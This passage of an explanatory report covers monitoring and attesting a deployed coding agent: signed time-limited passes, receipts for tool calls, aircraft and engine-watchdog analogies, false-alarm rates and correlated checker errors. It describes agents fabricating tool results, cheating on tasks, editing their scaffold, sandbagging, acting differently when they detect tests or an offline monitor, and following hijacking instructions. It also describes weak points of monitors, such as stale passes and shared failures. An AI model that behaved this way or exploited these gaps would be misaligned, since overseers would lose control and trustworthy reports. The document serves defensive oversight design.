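HMAC is a hash that only someone with the secret key can compute, and the model never receives the key. The system looks for a matching receipt for every claim about a tool. It also labels claims by their source, such as direct tool output, inference from that output, or no evidence. In Basu's tests, the system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened. Basu inserted these errors into otherwise correct replies, so agents' own false claims may be harder to catch.

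In this design the scaffold holds the signing key, which is a risk if the agent can edit the scaffold. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the signing into a separate program between the agent and its tools. If the agent and this program run on the same machine, Maxwell advises giving the program its own user account so that the agent's commands can't read the key file. The program's receipts distinguish calls that succeeded, failed, crashed or never started.

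Matching free text to receipts remains difficult. On 60 live replies, Maxwell's program caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 legitimate ones. The design also does not protect against a tool that reports success while returning false information. A receipt for the file-hash tool, for example, proves only that the tool ran and what it returned.

### Two routes for a verdict

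The monitor's verdict can reach the code server in two ways, both named by Birkholz and colleagues. In the *passport model*, the checked machine sends its evidence to the Verifier, receives a verdict and presents it to the Relying Party, as a traveller presents a passport at the border. In the *background-check model*, the Relying Party receives the evidence, forwards it to the Verifier and gets the verdict back directly, as an employer might contact an applicant's former university.

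The ten-minute pass described earlier follows the passport model. The agent carries the verdict, so the code server has to rule out two kinds of fraud. If the pass had no signature, the agent or anyone controlling the scaffold could write one. With a signature but no time limit, the agent could go on using an old pass after the system had changed. The code server therefore accepts a pass only if the monitor signed it and:

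**time of use − time of verdict < permitted age**

Suppose the monitor issues a pass at 14:00 that expires at 14:10. If someone replaces the system prompt at 14:03 and the next comparison fails at 14:05, the agent can still present the pass until it expires. A shorter time limit reduces how long an outdated pass can be used, but the agent has to renew its pass more often. The pass also has to name the agent it covers, or an unvalidated agent could use it.

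With a background check, the agent never holds the verdict, so it cannot present an old one as current. But the evidence still comes from the machine being checked, and Birkholz and colleagues require every message on either route to be protected against alteration and replay. The background check also depends more on the monitor being available. If the monitor goes offline, the code server cannot approve anything new, whereas an agent with a valid pass can continue until the pass expires.

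A verdict can also be tied to a particular piece of work. In a small experiment with an emulated security chip, Sokolov combined a hash of an agent's recorded result with a fresh nonce and had the chip sign both along with its measurements. The verifier accepted the genuine report, marked one with a changed model measurement as "contested" and a replayed one as "expired". It also rejected a forged result attached to a genuine report.

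When the agent writes "the monitor has confirmed my configuration" in the chat, the sentence has no signature or timestamp, even if the agent holds a valid pass. The code server can ignore the sentence and verify the pass, but the employee reading the chat has only the sentence. The company should therefore display the monitor's verdict in a part of the screen that the model cannot write to.

### Where "itself" ends

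When a model relays a verdict from the scaffold or monitor, the system has checked itself if "the system" means all three together. If it means the model alone, another component did the checking. People easily switch between these meanings. Someone who reads a blood pressure cuff and says "my blood pressure is normal" has checked their own blood pressure, but nobody concludes that they can feel it.

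Attestation has the same ambiguity, because Birkholz and colleagues allow one device to hold several roles at once. Their example is a large network router in which a main module collects evidence from the other modules and can also evaluate it before sending the results outside. The recipient gets a report from the router about itself, even though one module inside it examined the others.

*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-verifying" in a narrow sense, for evidence that comes with the program needed to interpret it. The checked machine supplies or names this program, but the Verifier runs it in a sandbox, applies its own policy and signs the result, which includes the program's hash. Someone has to compare that hash with a list of approved programs, because otherwise a machine could supply a program that accepts any evidence.

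Whether the company counts the monitor as part of "the system" is only a matter of wording. The choice changes none of the expected answers in the table of tests, and a monitor that the agent cannot alter is equally well protected either way. But the company needs to know which component took the measurements and judged them, for three practical reasons.

A separate checker is not independent of the system it checks if they share a model, a reference file or a specification that both misread, because both can then fail in the same way. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both its program and the expected results of its tests. The program passed those tests but failed four of five outside checks. An external auditor who used Kimi K3 to write the tests could have made the same mistake.

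How to fix a false report also depends on what produced it. If an agent wrongly says that it is in its validated configuration, an engineer might need to delete an old prompt line, point the hashing tool at the right file, correct the monitor's record or recalibrate an internal sense. In Gurram's experiments, changing how the scaffold handled replies would have been a more direct way to fix many false reports than retraining the models.

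The last reason concerns what a company can claim. If a vendor advertises a model that "monitors its own alignment" but the model is repeating a separate monitor's verdicts, the claim describes the vendor's whole product and isn't evidence that the model can introspect. A customer who moves the same weights into another scaffold loses the check, but the model may still produce reports of one.

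## Where do cars, aircraft and engine controllers put this check?

Safety engineers faced this choice long before language models, and they put the check in different places in different machines. In an automated car, the driving system does the check. Aircraft designers give it to a small separate monitor. In an engine controller, a processor checks its own output, and a separate module tests that processor.

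### Automated cars

An automated car's counterpart to the validated envelope is its *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions its designers intended it to drive in. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines levels 0 to 5 of driving automation, gives the example of a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. An ODD describes roads, weather and traffic, so it most closely matches the task types row in the payments company's March record. J3016 treats faults inside the vehicle separately, as system failures.

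At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver supervises and decides whether the system is suitable for the road. From Level 3 upward, the system has to detect the limits of its ODD, if it has any. A Level 3 system can be switched on only inside its ODD. When it is about to exceed a limit, it signals a person in the car or at a remote station to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. A Level 4 system can't rely on anyone being ready to take over, so it performs the fallback itself and brings the car to a *minimal risk condition*, which is a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder.

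Recognising a limit takes judgement. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 3 system that needs visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where they are obscured. It continues by following the car ahead and a digital map. When the lines disappear for longer, it prompts the person to take over.

SAE's levels only classify systems, and regulators set the legal duties. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's supervision. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself. If the system can predict that the driver will need to take over, such as at the end of the motorway, it must send the request early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver does nothing. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires fully automated vehicles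 to recognise the limits of their ODD and anticipate leaving it. UN regulators have since drafted broader rules that also require a safety case from manufacturers.

At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so the request has to come more than half a kilometre ahead. A camera would struggle to recognise roadworks at that distance. CEDR, the association of Europe's national road authorities, says advance information about weather, roadworks, traffic jams and tunnels can give a Level 3 system time for an orderly handover.

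J3016 defines an automated driving system as all the hardware and software that together do the driving, including the cameras and the map. SAE doesn't specify which of these components compares conditions with the ODD, so J3016 isn't a precedent for having a model check itself. At the payments company, the equivalent of the driving system is the model and scaffold together. SAE also describes a separate vehicle function, outside the driving system, that stops the car if the person never responds or if a failure disables the driving system completely.

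### Aircraft

*Run-time assurance* allows an aircraft to use flight software that is too complex to verify completely. A simple, trusted monitor watches the aircraft and switches to a simple recovery function before the complex software can take the aircraft past a safety limit. ASTM International's standard F3269, first published in 2017 for drones and later extended to other aircraft, sets out this arrangement. There must be strong evidence that the monitor, switch and recovery function work, but the evidence for the complex software can be weaker.

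The idea comes from *Simplex*, an architecture that the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which had a new, sophisticated main flight controller and a backup based on the well-understood control laws of the 747.

The switching rule depends on the set *R* of recoverable states, from which the recovery function can still keep the aircraft within its limits. The monitor switches when:

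**the aircraft could leave *R* before the recovery function takes effect.**

Waiting until the aircraft reaches the limit would be too late. Suppose a drone must stay above 30 metres and its recovery function stops any descent and climbs. The monitor needs a margin above the limit:

**margin = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *e***

Here *v* is the fastest the drone could be descending when the recovery function takes over, *t* is the delay before that happens, *a* is the upward acceleration during recovery, and *e* is the altimeter's largest error. With invented values of *v* = 10 m/s, *t* = 0.5 s, *a* = 5 m/s² and *e* = 3 m, the margin is 5 + 10 + 3 = 18 metres, so the monitor switches when the altimeter reads 48 metres. At 20 m/s, the margin is 10 + 40 + 3 = 53 metres, so the monitor must switch at 83 metres. A wide margin reduces performance because the monitor interrupts some descents that would have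 ended safely.

The monitor needs only the drone's height and a limit on its descent speed. It can catch faults that nobody predicted because its check doesn't depend on why the complex software is descending. But if both use the same altimeter and it sticks at 60 metres, the software may fly the drone into the ground without triggering the monitor. The recovery function also has to be safe wherever the monitor might trigger it, which climbing would not be if the drone were under a bridge.

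### Engine controllers

Electronic engine control replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, the flap that lets air into the engine, with a computer. A fault in that computer could make a car accelerate when nobody has pressed the pedal. A working group of German carmakers standardised a way of monitoring for such faults, known as E-Gas, which *Efficient application of multicore processors* dates to the 1990s. Texas Instruments (2023) describes it as a well-trusted design that can also suit other applications. It has three levels:

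- the *function level* reads the pedal and controls air, fuel and ignition;
- the *monitoring level*, on the same processor, checks that the engine is not producing more power than the driver's command allows;
- the *control level* checks the processor with the help of a separate module, which can cut the engine's power.

In a patent for the German supplier Bosch, Bederna and Zeller, in *Method and arrangement for controlling the drive unit of a vehicle*, describe how the separate module, called a watchdog, questions the processor:

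1. The watchdog sends a randomly chosen query, which determines which monitoring programs the processor must run.
2. Each time the processor enters one of these programs, it adds one to a first counter. Each time it leaves one, it adds two to a second counter.
3. The processor sends both totals to the watchdog, which compares them with the totals that the query should produce.
4. If they differ, the watchdog resets the processor and, where necessary, limits the engine's power or cuts the signal to the throttle.

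If the query selects three programs, the correct answer is 3 and 6. If the processor skips one, it returns 2 and 4. If it enters the third program but jumps out before the end, it returns 3 and 4. Because the queries vary, a processor that keeps sending an old answer will soon send a wrong one. The watchdog can also check timing. In an example system in *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization* (2015), it opens an emergency switch if an answer is wrong, too late or too early.

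The totals show that the monitoring programs ran, but not that they calculated correctly. A damaged processor could run every program in the right order and still miscalculate the engine's torque (its turning force), both when controlling the engine and when monitoring it. A later patent, *Method and device for controlling a vehicle drive unit*, addresses this shared failure by giving the monitoring level a problem that it should detect.

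Normally, the monitoring level calculates the permitted torque from the pedal position and engine speed, and the actual torque from the engine's speed, load and ignition timing. It adds one to a fault counter whenever the actual torque is too high, and subtracts one otherwise. In suitable driving conditions, the module can start a test every 200 milliseconds. During the test, the processor replaces some of the real measurements with values that imply too much torque. If the monitoring works, the counter rises to its maximum and the processor reports a fault, which the module treats as a pass.

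If no report arrives, the cause may be harmless, because cruise control can raise the permitted torque. The module therefore continues the test with the limit calculated from the pedal alone. If there is still no report, it either cuts fuel, ignition and air or restricts the engine to emergency operation.

The module gives the processor a task with a known answer, so a faulty processor can't pass just by reporting that it works. *Heartbeats*, regular signals that a component is still running, provide weaker evidence. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a design for automated cars that adds similar question-and-answer checks to heartbeats to catch memory and processor faults.

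According to *EGAS Architecture Concept*, a summary of the design by the engineer nvdungx, the working group's guidelines also require every driving cycle to include a test of the shut-off paths that cut the power. They call for graded responses and permit stopping the engine only when no other response would keep the car controllable.

### Why the answers differ

The table compares the three designs. The entries on shared failures are examples of the main weakness in each.

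| | Automated car | Aircraft | Engine controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the comparison | the driving system | a separate monitor | the processor for torque, a separate module for the processor |
| Data it needs | camera images, maps, road information | a few flight measurements | pedal and engine measurements; answers to known questions |
| Time to respond | seconds | half a second in the drone example | milliseconds for torque |
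| Difficulty of the comparison | high | low | low |
| Failure that checker and checked could share | a camera fault that hides both an obstacle and the bad visibility | a stuck altimeter | a processor fault, unless the module's test exposes it |

The car's designers had little choice but to put the check inside the driving system. Recognising that fog has become too thick or that lane lines have disappeared requires interpreting the road scene, which the driving system already does. A fully separate checker would need its own cameras and perception software, which would be about as hard to verify as the driving system's own. With the check inside the driving system, however, one perception error can affect both the driving and the check.

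Aircraft designers can separate the monitor from the complex function it checks because they can reduce safety to a few measurements and a calculation. The monitor needs copies of some sensor data, or preferably its own sensors, but it does not have to interpret the complex function's plans.

The E-Gas design is partly a compromise over cost. Bederna and Zeller wanted to avoid the second computer that earlier engine controllers used for monitoring, because extra parts cost money and can fail. The processor already receives the pedal and engine signals and can check the torque every few milliseconds. The separate module doesn't receive those signals, so it can't judge whether the torque is right. It can be cheap and simple because it only compares answers. Texas Instruments warns designers who adapt its chips to such arrangements to look for failures that could affect several parts at once.

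### Where the comparison with language models fails

The payments company can use some of these methods directly. A separate monitor can compare digests and count notes as easily as an aircraft monitor compares heights. Size limits can also have margins: if the agent can add at most 800 tokens to its memory between two checks, the monitor should act at 9,200 tokens to keep the total within 10,000. Like E-Gas, the company could also test its own check, in this case by sending it a prompt with one altered character and confirming that the prompt fails.

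Instructions and behaviour are much harder to treat this way. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026) contrasts the explicit requirements of conventional software tests with goals for agents such as "escalate appropriately", which are incomplete and depend on context. Engineers can calculate the permitted torque from the pedal position and engine speed, but nobody has a formula for an agent's permitted response to a bug report. A digest can show whether the wording of the system prompt has changed, but not whether the agent still interprets it the same way.

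There is also no known measure of how close a prompt or a note is to causing trouble. A drone at 50 metres is closer to its lower height limit than one at 80, and its descent speed determines how soon it could reach that limit. The length of an agent's notes is a poor guide to whether they will encourage cheating. Without a measure of distance or a limit on how fast behaviour can change, the company can't calculate a margin. If it tests the cheating rate weekly and the agent handles 200 requests a day, up to 1,400 requests could pass between a change in behaviour and the next test.

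The E-Gas exchange also relies on every question having one correct answer. A language model that is working properly can answer the same question in different ways, so a single unexpected reply is weak evidence of a fault. Arithmetic questions do have exact answers, but a correct reply to one is poor evidence about whether the model will cheat on a coding task. The model might also recognise the test and behave differently. Engine software does this only if someone programs it to, as Volkswagen's engineers did for emissions tests, whereas a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

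E-Gas and run-time assurance mainly guard against faults and design errors. Protection against tampering matters less there than for the coding agent, because an engine program does not rewrite its own watchdog.

Stopping is easier for the coding agent than for an aircraft, because the existing billing code keeps running if the monitor does not issue a pass. But an agent halfway through converting a payments database would need a tested way to undo or finish the conversion, much as an aircraft needs a recovery function.

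Research on how long evidence about agents remains valid is also sparse. Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 papers and classed 105 under behavioural evaluation but only 14 under temporal validity, which includes whether an agent's behaviour drifts as its memory, software and workflows change.

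## How should the work be divided among the components?

The payments company has to divide the work entry by entry, because some entries in its March record, such as the digests, are as easy to check as an aircraft's height limit, while others, such as the task types, are as hard to check as whether fog is too thick to drive in. The division below assumes that the serving machine sends attestation reports to the isolated monitor, which also receives a copy of the traffic between the scaffold and the serving stack.

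### The four jobs for each entry

The monitor keeps the reference values for every entry. The evaluators who ran the March tests sign the record, and the monitor stores it on its own machine, where the agent can't access it. The table shows which component measures, which compares and which acts.

| Entry | Who measures | Who compares | Who acts on a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | serving machine | monitor | code server refuses changes |
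| Precision | serving machine, plus a verifier with a trusted copy of the model | monitor | code server refuses changes; an engineer investigates if only the verifier finds a difference |
| System prompt | monitor, from the copied traffic | monitor | code server refuses changes |
| Tools | monitor for definitions, a test program for behaviour | monitor | code server refuses changes |
| Memory size | scaffold and monitor | monitor | scaffold warns, code server refuses changes |
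| Task types | a separate reviewer model | reviewer model | a person decides |
| Cheating rate | evaluators, on a copy of the agent | monitor | evaluators repeat the test, then stop the agent |

The serving machine measures the weights because the model cannot read them and the scaffold receives only a name. The machine should not also compare the measurement with the reference value, since whoever loads the wrong file could supply a reference value that matches it.

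Checking numerical precision takes two measurements. The first is a digest of the serving program and its settings, which reveals a new release but does not establish what arithmetic the chips perform. A verifier therefore also reruns a sample of replies through a trusted copy of the model, as in Karvonen and colleagues' method. If the weights are secret, only the provider or an auditor with access to them can do the rerun.

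The scaffold can hash the system prompt and tool definitions before each call and stop a faulty session early. But the agent may be able to edit the scaffold, so the monitor takes its own measurement from the copied traffic, and that measurement is decisive. A tool's behaviour can also change while its definition stays the same, so a test program regularly sends each tool fixed requests and reports any changes in the results to the monitor.

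The monitor can count only the memory notes that reach the model, while the scaffold can also count stored notes it has not loaded.

Checking the task types entry requires a language model. A reviewer model with different weights from the agent's reads the employee's request and classifies it. The reviewer makes too many mistakes to be allowed to stop work on its own, so a person decides what to do about the requests it flags.

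Evaluators can't measure a cheating rate from a single session, and Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that the agent's own estimate would be far too low. Evaluators therefore run a copy of the agent on the test tasks, and the monitor compares the count with the limit of 20.

The agent's own model has no required job in this division. It can still report doubts, which prompt another component to measure again.

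### Evidence from outside the agent

A monitor that gets all its information from the agent can inherit the agent's mistakes. Wetzk (2026), in *Epi-Logic*, therefore requires at least one relevant signal that the monitored agent neither produces nor passes on. *Epi-Logic* is a conceptual proposal without experiments, but Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, give a mathematical reason for such a requirement. They study AI planners that work from other agents' reports, and they split the chance of a wrong decision into two parts:

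**chance of a wrong decision = *V*(*H*) + *e*(*H*)**

Here *H* is the available information, *V*(*H*) is the lowest error rate anyone could achieve with it, and *e*(*H*) is the additional error from using it badly. Reviewing the same reports again can reduce only *e*(*H*), but consulting a new source can also reduce *V*(*H*).

For example, imagine that the reviewer model sees only the agent's summary of each request, and that 30% of the requests summarised as "a fix to the refund logic" are really for new features. With no other information, the reviewer does best by accepting them all, and it is wrong 30% of the time. A more capable reviewer, or ten reviewers, would do no better with the same summary. Reading the employee's original message could remove most of this error.

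*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) proves a related condition for monitors. A monitor can answer a question exactly only if any two histories it cannot tell apart have the same answer. Filtering the monitor's input can break this condition. For example, if a rule requires approval within the last six events, discarding some routine events can make an old approval appear recent. The payments company would run a similar risk if it deleted parts of the copied traffic to save space.

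### What each check has to specify

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to make robots safe and dependable, lists five things that developers should specify for every condition they monitor. The table applies the list to two of the company's entries, using invented values.

| What to specify | System prompt | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | the model receives the instructions that the evaluators tested | the agent cheats no more often than the March limit allows |
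| Signal and how often to measure it | digest from the copied traffic, at every request | 500 test tasks, every night |
| Rule for a failure | any difference from the March digest | more than 20 cases of cheating |
| Response and deadline | no new pass, and the last one expires within ten minutes | a second run with new tasks within a day, then no new passes if it also fails |
| Who resolves it | the engineer responsible for the prompt, with the evaluators' approval | the head of the evaluation team |

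Even with nightly tests, up to 400 requests could pass between a rise in cheating and the end of the second test run. The company could reduce this risk by having a person approve every change during the second run.

The survey also warns that monitors themselves fail, for example because their information is out of date, their thresholds are wrong or they raise more alerts than people can handle. The company therefore has to specify what happens when a monitor stops working.

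### Four changes

The table shows how the division copes with four changes. The last column covers the monitor and the components that report to it.

| Change | Agent's model | Scaffold | Monitor and its sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone loads fine-tuned weights under the old name | does not notice | does not notice | notice at the next attestation |
| Other code adds a line to the prompt | reads the line but cannot tell that it is new | notices if it checks the finished prompt | notice at the first request |
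| A new release of the serving software rounds some operations differently | does not notice | does not notice | notice the release, and may notice its effects |
| Bug repair gradually turns into building new features | may notice | does not notice | may notice, through the reviewer model |

The monitor will detect swapped weights only if the attestation covers the bytes the machine loaded. Without attestation, the company can only compare replies, which may miss a lightly fine-tuned copy.

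A precision fault that occurs without a new release is harder to detect. If a damaged chip causes the fault, every digest still matches, and only the verifier can find it. Suppose the fault affects one reply in 1,000 and the verifier reruns 100 replies a day. After ten days, the chance that the verifier has rerun at least one faulty reply is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

No component is certain to detect the drift into new features. The weights, prompt and tools all match the record, and each request may differ only slightly from the one before. Wetzk points out that a program can check whether formal conditions hold, but that it is an empirical question whether those conditions cover every way the system could leave its valid range.

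The company might train a small classifier on the March sessions to recognise unusual ones, but such a classifier could be least reliable after the drift it is supposed to detect. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors for agents that follow an attacker's planted instructions. To simulate unfamiliar tools, they hid a growing share of the tool names. When all the names were hidden, one detector flagged 66% of legitimate sessions, up from 19%, and another flagged 74%, up from 4.5%. All the detectors they trained on one benchmark performed at chance on a second.

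A general language model did much better on the second benchmark. In a method called AlignmentCheck, the model reads the user's request and the agent's actions and judges whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. It scored a hijacked run above a normal one 93% of the time without training on either benchmark. Hijacking differs from drift, but this result supports giving the task types entry to a general model that reads the employee's request.

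### Checkers that share mistakes

A second reviewer would catch some of the requests that the first one misses, though fewer than a simple multiplication suggests. If each reviewer misses 10% of departures from the envelope and their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. In practice, both may misread the same ambiguous sentence. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, defines a common-cause failure as one in which two or more items fail close together because of a single shared cause. Engineers often estimate its effect with the *beta-factor model*:

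**share that both miss ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²**

Here *p* is each checker's miss rate and *β* is the share of its misses that have a shared cause. If *p* is 10% and *β* is one fifth, both checkers miss about 2.6% of cases, with 2% due to the shared cause and 0.64% due to separate misses that coincide. A third checker with the same weakness reduces the total only to about 2.05%, and adding more checkers like it can't bring the total below 2%.

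Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often language models share mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes that such a panel is worth:

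**effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)**

The panel of *k* = 9 judges had an average error correlation of *r* = 0.391, making it equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Its majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same error rates. Giving better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. The judges were older models doing a language task, so the exact figures may not apply to current reviewers. But the results suggest that the company would gain more from a different kind of evidence, such as a record of which files the agent changed, than from several more models reading the same request.

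In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) recommends supervisors with different perspectives. The supervisors can be people or AI systems, and they may form their assessments before comparing them. Assessing independently first prevents one supervisor's mistake from influencing the others, but it cannot correct a mistake they all make separately.

A checker that performs at chance adds nothing, even if it seems to reduce misses. Suppose a model reports a departure in half of all sessions, regardless of their condition, as a coin flip would. If the company acts when either the model or a reviewer raises an alarm, the reviewer's 10% miss rate falls to 5%, but the model also flags half of all normal sessions. If the company acts only when both raise an alarm, it discards half of the reviewer's correct alarms along with half of the false ones. The self-reports of most models in Ferrara's experiments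 would therefore add nothing to this check.

### False alarms when departures are rare

False flags already outnumbered correct ones when 4 of the agent's 200 daily requests were not bug repair, and rarer departures make the proportion worse. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that this makes the false-alarm rate the main limit on systems that detect break-ins to computers. The share of correct alarms is:

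**correct share = *πh* / (*πh* + (1 − *π*)*f*)**

Here *π* is the share of sessions outside the envelope, *h* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of normal sessions that it wrongly flags. If one in 1,000 of 100,000 sessions is outside the envelope, a detector with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate catches 99 of the 100 departures and also flags 999 of the 99,900 normal sessions. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are correct. At 200 sessions a day, the company would get about two false alarms a day and one real departure every five days.

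Published tests can hide this problem. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors scored hijacked sessions above normal ones 88% of the time, but at its chosen threshold, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct if 2% of sessions were attacks, and only 0.4% if 0.1% were. AlignmentCheck, using Claude Sonnet 5.5, flagged 88% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of normal ones on the second benchmark, so about a third of its alarms would be correct if 2% of runs were attacks.

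Digest comparisons largely avoid this problem because they almost never report a mismatch when the files are the same. The company can therefore refuse changes automatically when a digest doesn't match, even if mismatches are rare, but it should send the reviewer's flags to a person.

A second detector with the same error rates can screen the first one's alarms. If their errors are independent, 91% of the alarms that both raise are correct. If a fifth of each detector's false alarms have a shared cause, the figure falls to 32%. Lasting changes are easier to confirm than single departures because the company can collect more evidence. Swapped weights, for example, affect every later session.

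### When components disagree

Ferrando's monitoring software, AgenticRV, can combine verdicts in three ways: any rejection blocks the action, all monitors have to agree, or the monitor with the highest priority decides. Letting any rejection block a change suits the exact entries, whose alarms are nearly always correct, but it would work badly for statistical checks. Ten such checks, each with an independent 1% false-alarm rate, would together block almost 10% of normal sessions. A statistical alarm should lead to a second measurement or a person's decision.

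The agent's reports should only ever make the system more cautious. If the model reports that something is wrong, the monitor repeats its measurements, but a digest mismatch blocks the change even if the model reports that all is well. Ferrando similarly writes that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. A warning from the model should not be enough to stop the agent, because an attacker could plant text in a bug report that makes the model raise alarms repeatedly.

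Disagreement between components can also help engineers find a fault. If the scaffold's digest of the stored prompt matches but the monitor's digest from the traffic does not, code between the two has changed the text, as happened to Grok in July 2025. If the weights digest matches but the replies differ from those of the trusted copy, the serving software or hardware is the more likely cause.

### When a check cannot finish

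A monitor may lose its network connection, or the reviewer may be unable to classify a request. A *fail-open* system then lets the action proceed, while a *fail-closed* system blocks it. The payments company can set its system to fail open when the agent reads files and fail closed when the agent submits a change. The ten-minute pass already fails closed, because it expires if the monitor is offline. If the monitor is unavailable 1% of the time, the agent cannot submit changes for about seven hours a month, which the company can probably tolerate.

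The monitor should record an unfinished check separately from a pass or a failure. AgenticRV marks a monitor as out of step if it has missed events, so that the software does not silently rely on old information. Lu recommends stopping a test of an AI system if the evaluators can no longer monitor it adequately. Lu also warns that stopping an agent may leave its delegated or scheduled tasks running, so the company needs a record of these tasks and a way to cancel them.

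Wetzk proposes a warning state and a restricted state between full operation and a complete stop. In the restricted state, a person must approve consequential actions. This state suits requests that the reviewer cannot classify.

A monitor that blocks one attempt need not block every later one. Ferrando contrasts a monitor that stays in a failed state with one that judges each new request on its relevant history. Once an engineer restores the March prompt, the company's monitor can issue passes again while keeping the incident in its log. If it stopped issuing passes because the cheating rate rose, it should not resume automatically, because one better test run might be luck.

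### When a legitimate update fails the check

If a corrected prompt or a security fix to the serving program fails the check, copying the new digest into the record would make the check pass but provide no evidence about the new version.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends analysing what each safety-relevant change could affect. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, while changes to core behaviour may require a new evaluation. The company should test updates on a copy of the agent. Before release, its evaluators should sign a new record for the exact combination they tested.

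Many small updates can add up to a large change even if each passes its own test. Wetzk suggests a *drift budget*, a limit on the total change since the last full validation. When the changes exceed that limit, the system must be fully validated again. The company might, for example, allow ten minor edits to the prompt before it repeats all the March tests.

Some updates can't wait for testing. If the provider replaces the model without notice or a security flaw needs an immediate fix, the evaluators could sign a temporary record valid for two days. Until it expires, a person would approve every change the agent submits.

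### Should the model see the envelope and the verdicts?

A model that can read its limits can act on them before another component intervenes. If its instructions are to fix bugs in the billing code, it can point out that a new refund feature goes beyond them, then decline the request or ask for a review. The model also receives every message, note and tool result in the session, whereas the reviewer may see only the opening request. It may notice changes of meaning that no digest captures, such as when a request to "tidy up the refund logic" becomes a request for a new payment method ten messages later. Izawa and colleagues add that awareness of its own state could help a model detect tampering or unauthorised redeployment. They consider such defences impractical for now, because their trained adapter failed on unfamiliar quantization methods.

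But a model could also learn from the same record where the evaluators tested it. If it had aims that its developers did not intend, it could behave well on bug repairs and differently elsewhere. In the two precision studies, Izawa and colleagues mention the risk of *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming in a test, and Dai and Fan warn that a model that knows its precision could behave differently in evaluation than in deployment. Dai and Fan add that someone could use their pathway to trigger hidden behaviour only in quantized copies. Neither study tested whether a model would do these things.

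The monitor's verdicts are more sensitive than the envelope because they describe the present. If a model sees a message that the monitor is offline, it could learn that nobody is checking its actions at that moment. Lu recommends *silent monitoring* during tests, in which records of the agent's actions travel through a one-way channel and the findings go only to people or authorised controls. Otherwise, a capable agent might work out what the evaluators are looking for and change its behaviour. Silent monitoring is harder to maintain after release, because an agent will notice when the code server refuses its changes.

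Secrecy alone is also weak protection. The model can infer much of the envelope from its instructions and refused requests, and a coding agent might find the test tasks in the company's files.

A reasonable middle course is to decide entry by entry what the model sees. The weights digest is of no use to the model, which has no measurement to compare it with. The cheating limit would reveal how much misconduct the company tolerates, so the company should withhold it along with the test tasks. The task limits are useful to the model, and its instructions already reveal most of them. The company can write them as an instruction ("ask for a review if a request goes beyond bug repair") without mentioning any tests. Evaluators can also test requests beyond those limits so that the limits don't reveal where testing ended.

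The company can treat verdicts in a similar way. The agent could have a tool for sending doubts to the monitor, which would confirm only that it had received them. If a digest fails, the agent would learn that the code server had rejected its change, while the engineers would see the reason. The agent may need to see the reason for a memory warning, however, so that it can shorten its notes.

During the tests, the model has to see everything it will see after release. Otherwise the tests would not cover the released prompt, and a line added only after release would be a reliable sign that testing was over.

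The company can partly measure the effect of disclosure by running the cheating test with and without the added text. With 500 tasks in each condition, it would detect an increase from 2% to 5% about three times in four. A model that recognised both runs as tests could still behave well in both, so people should also inspect a random sample of real sessions for cheating.
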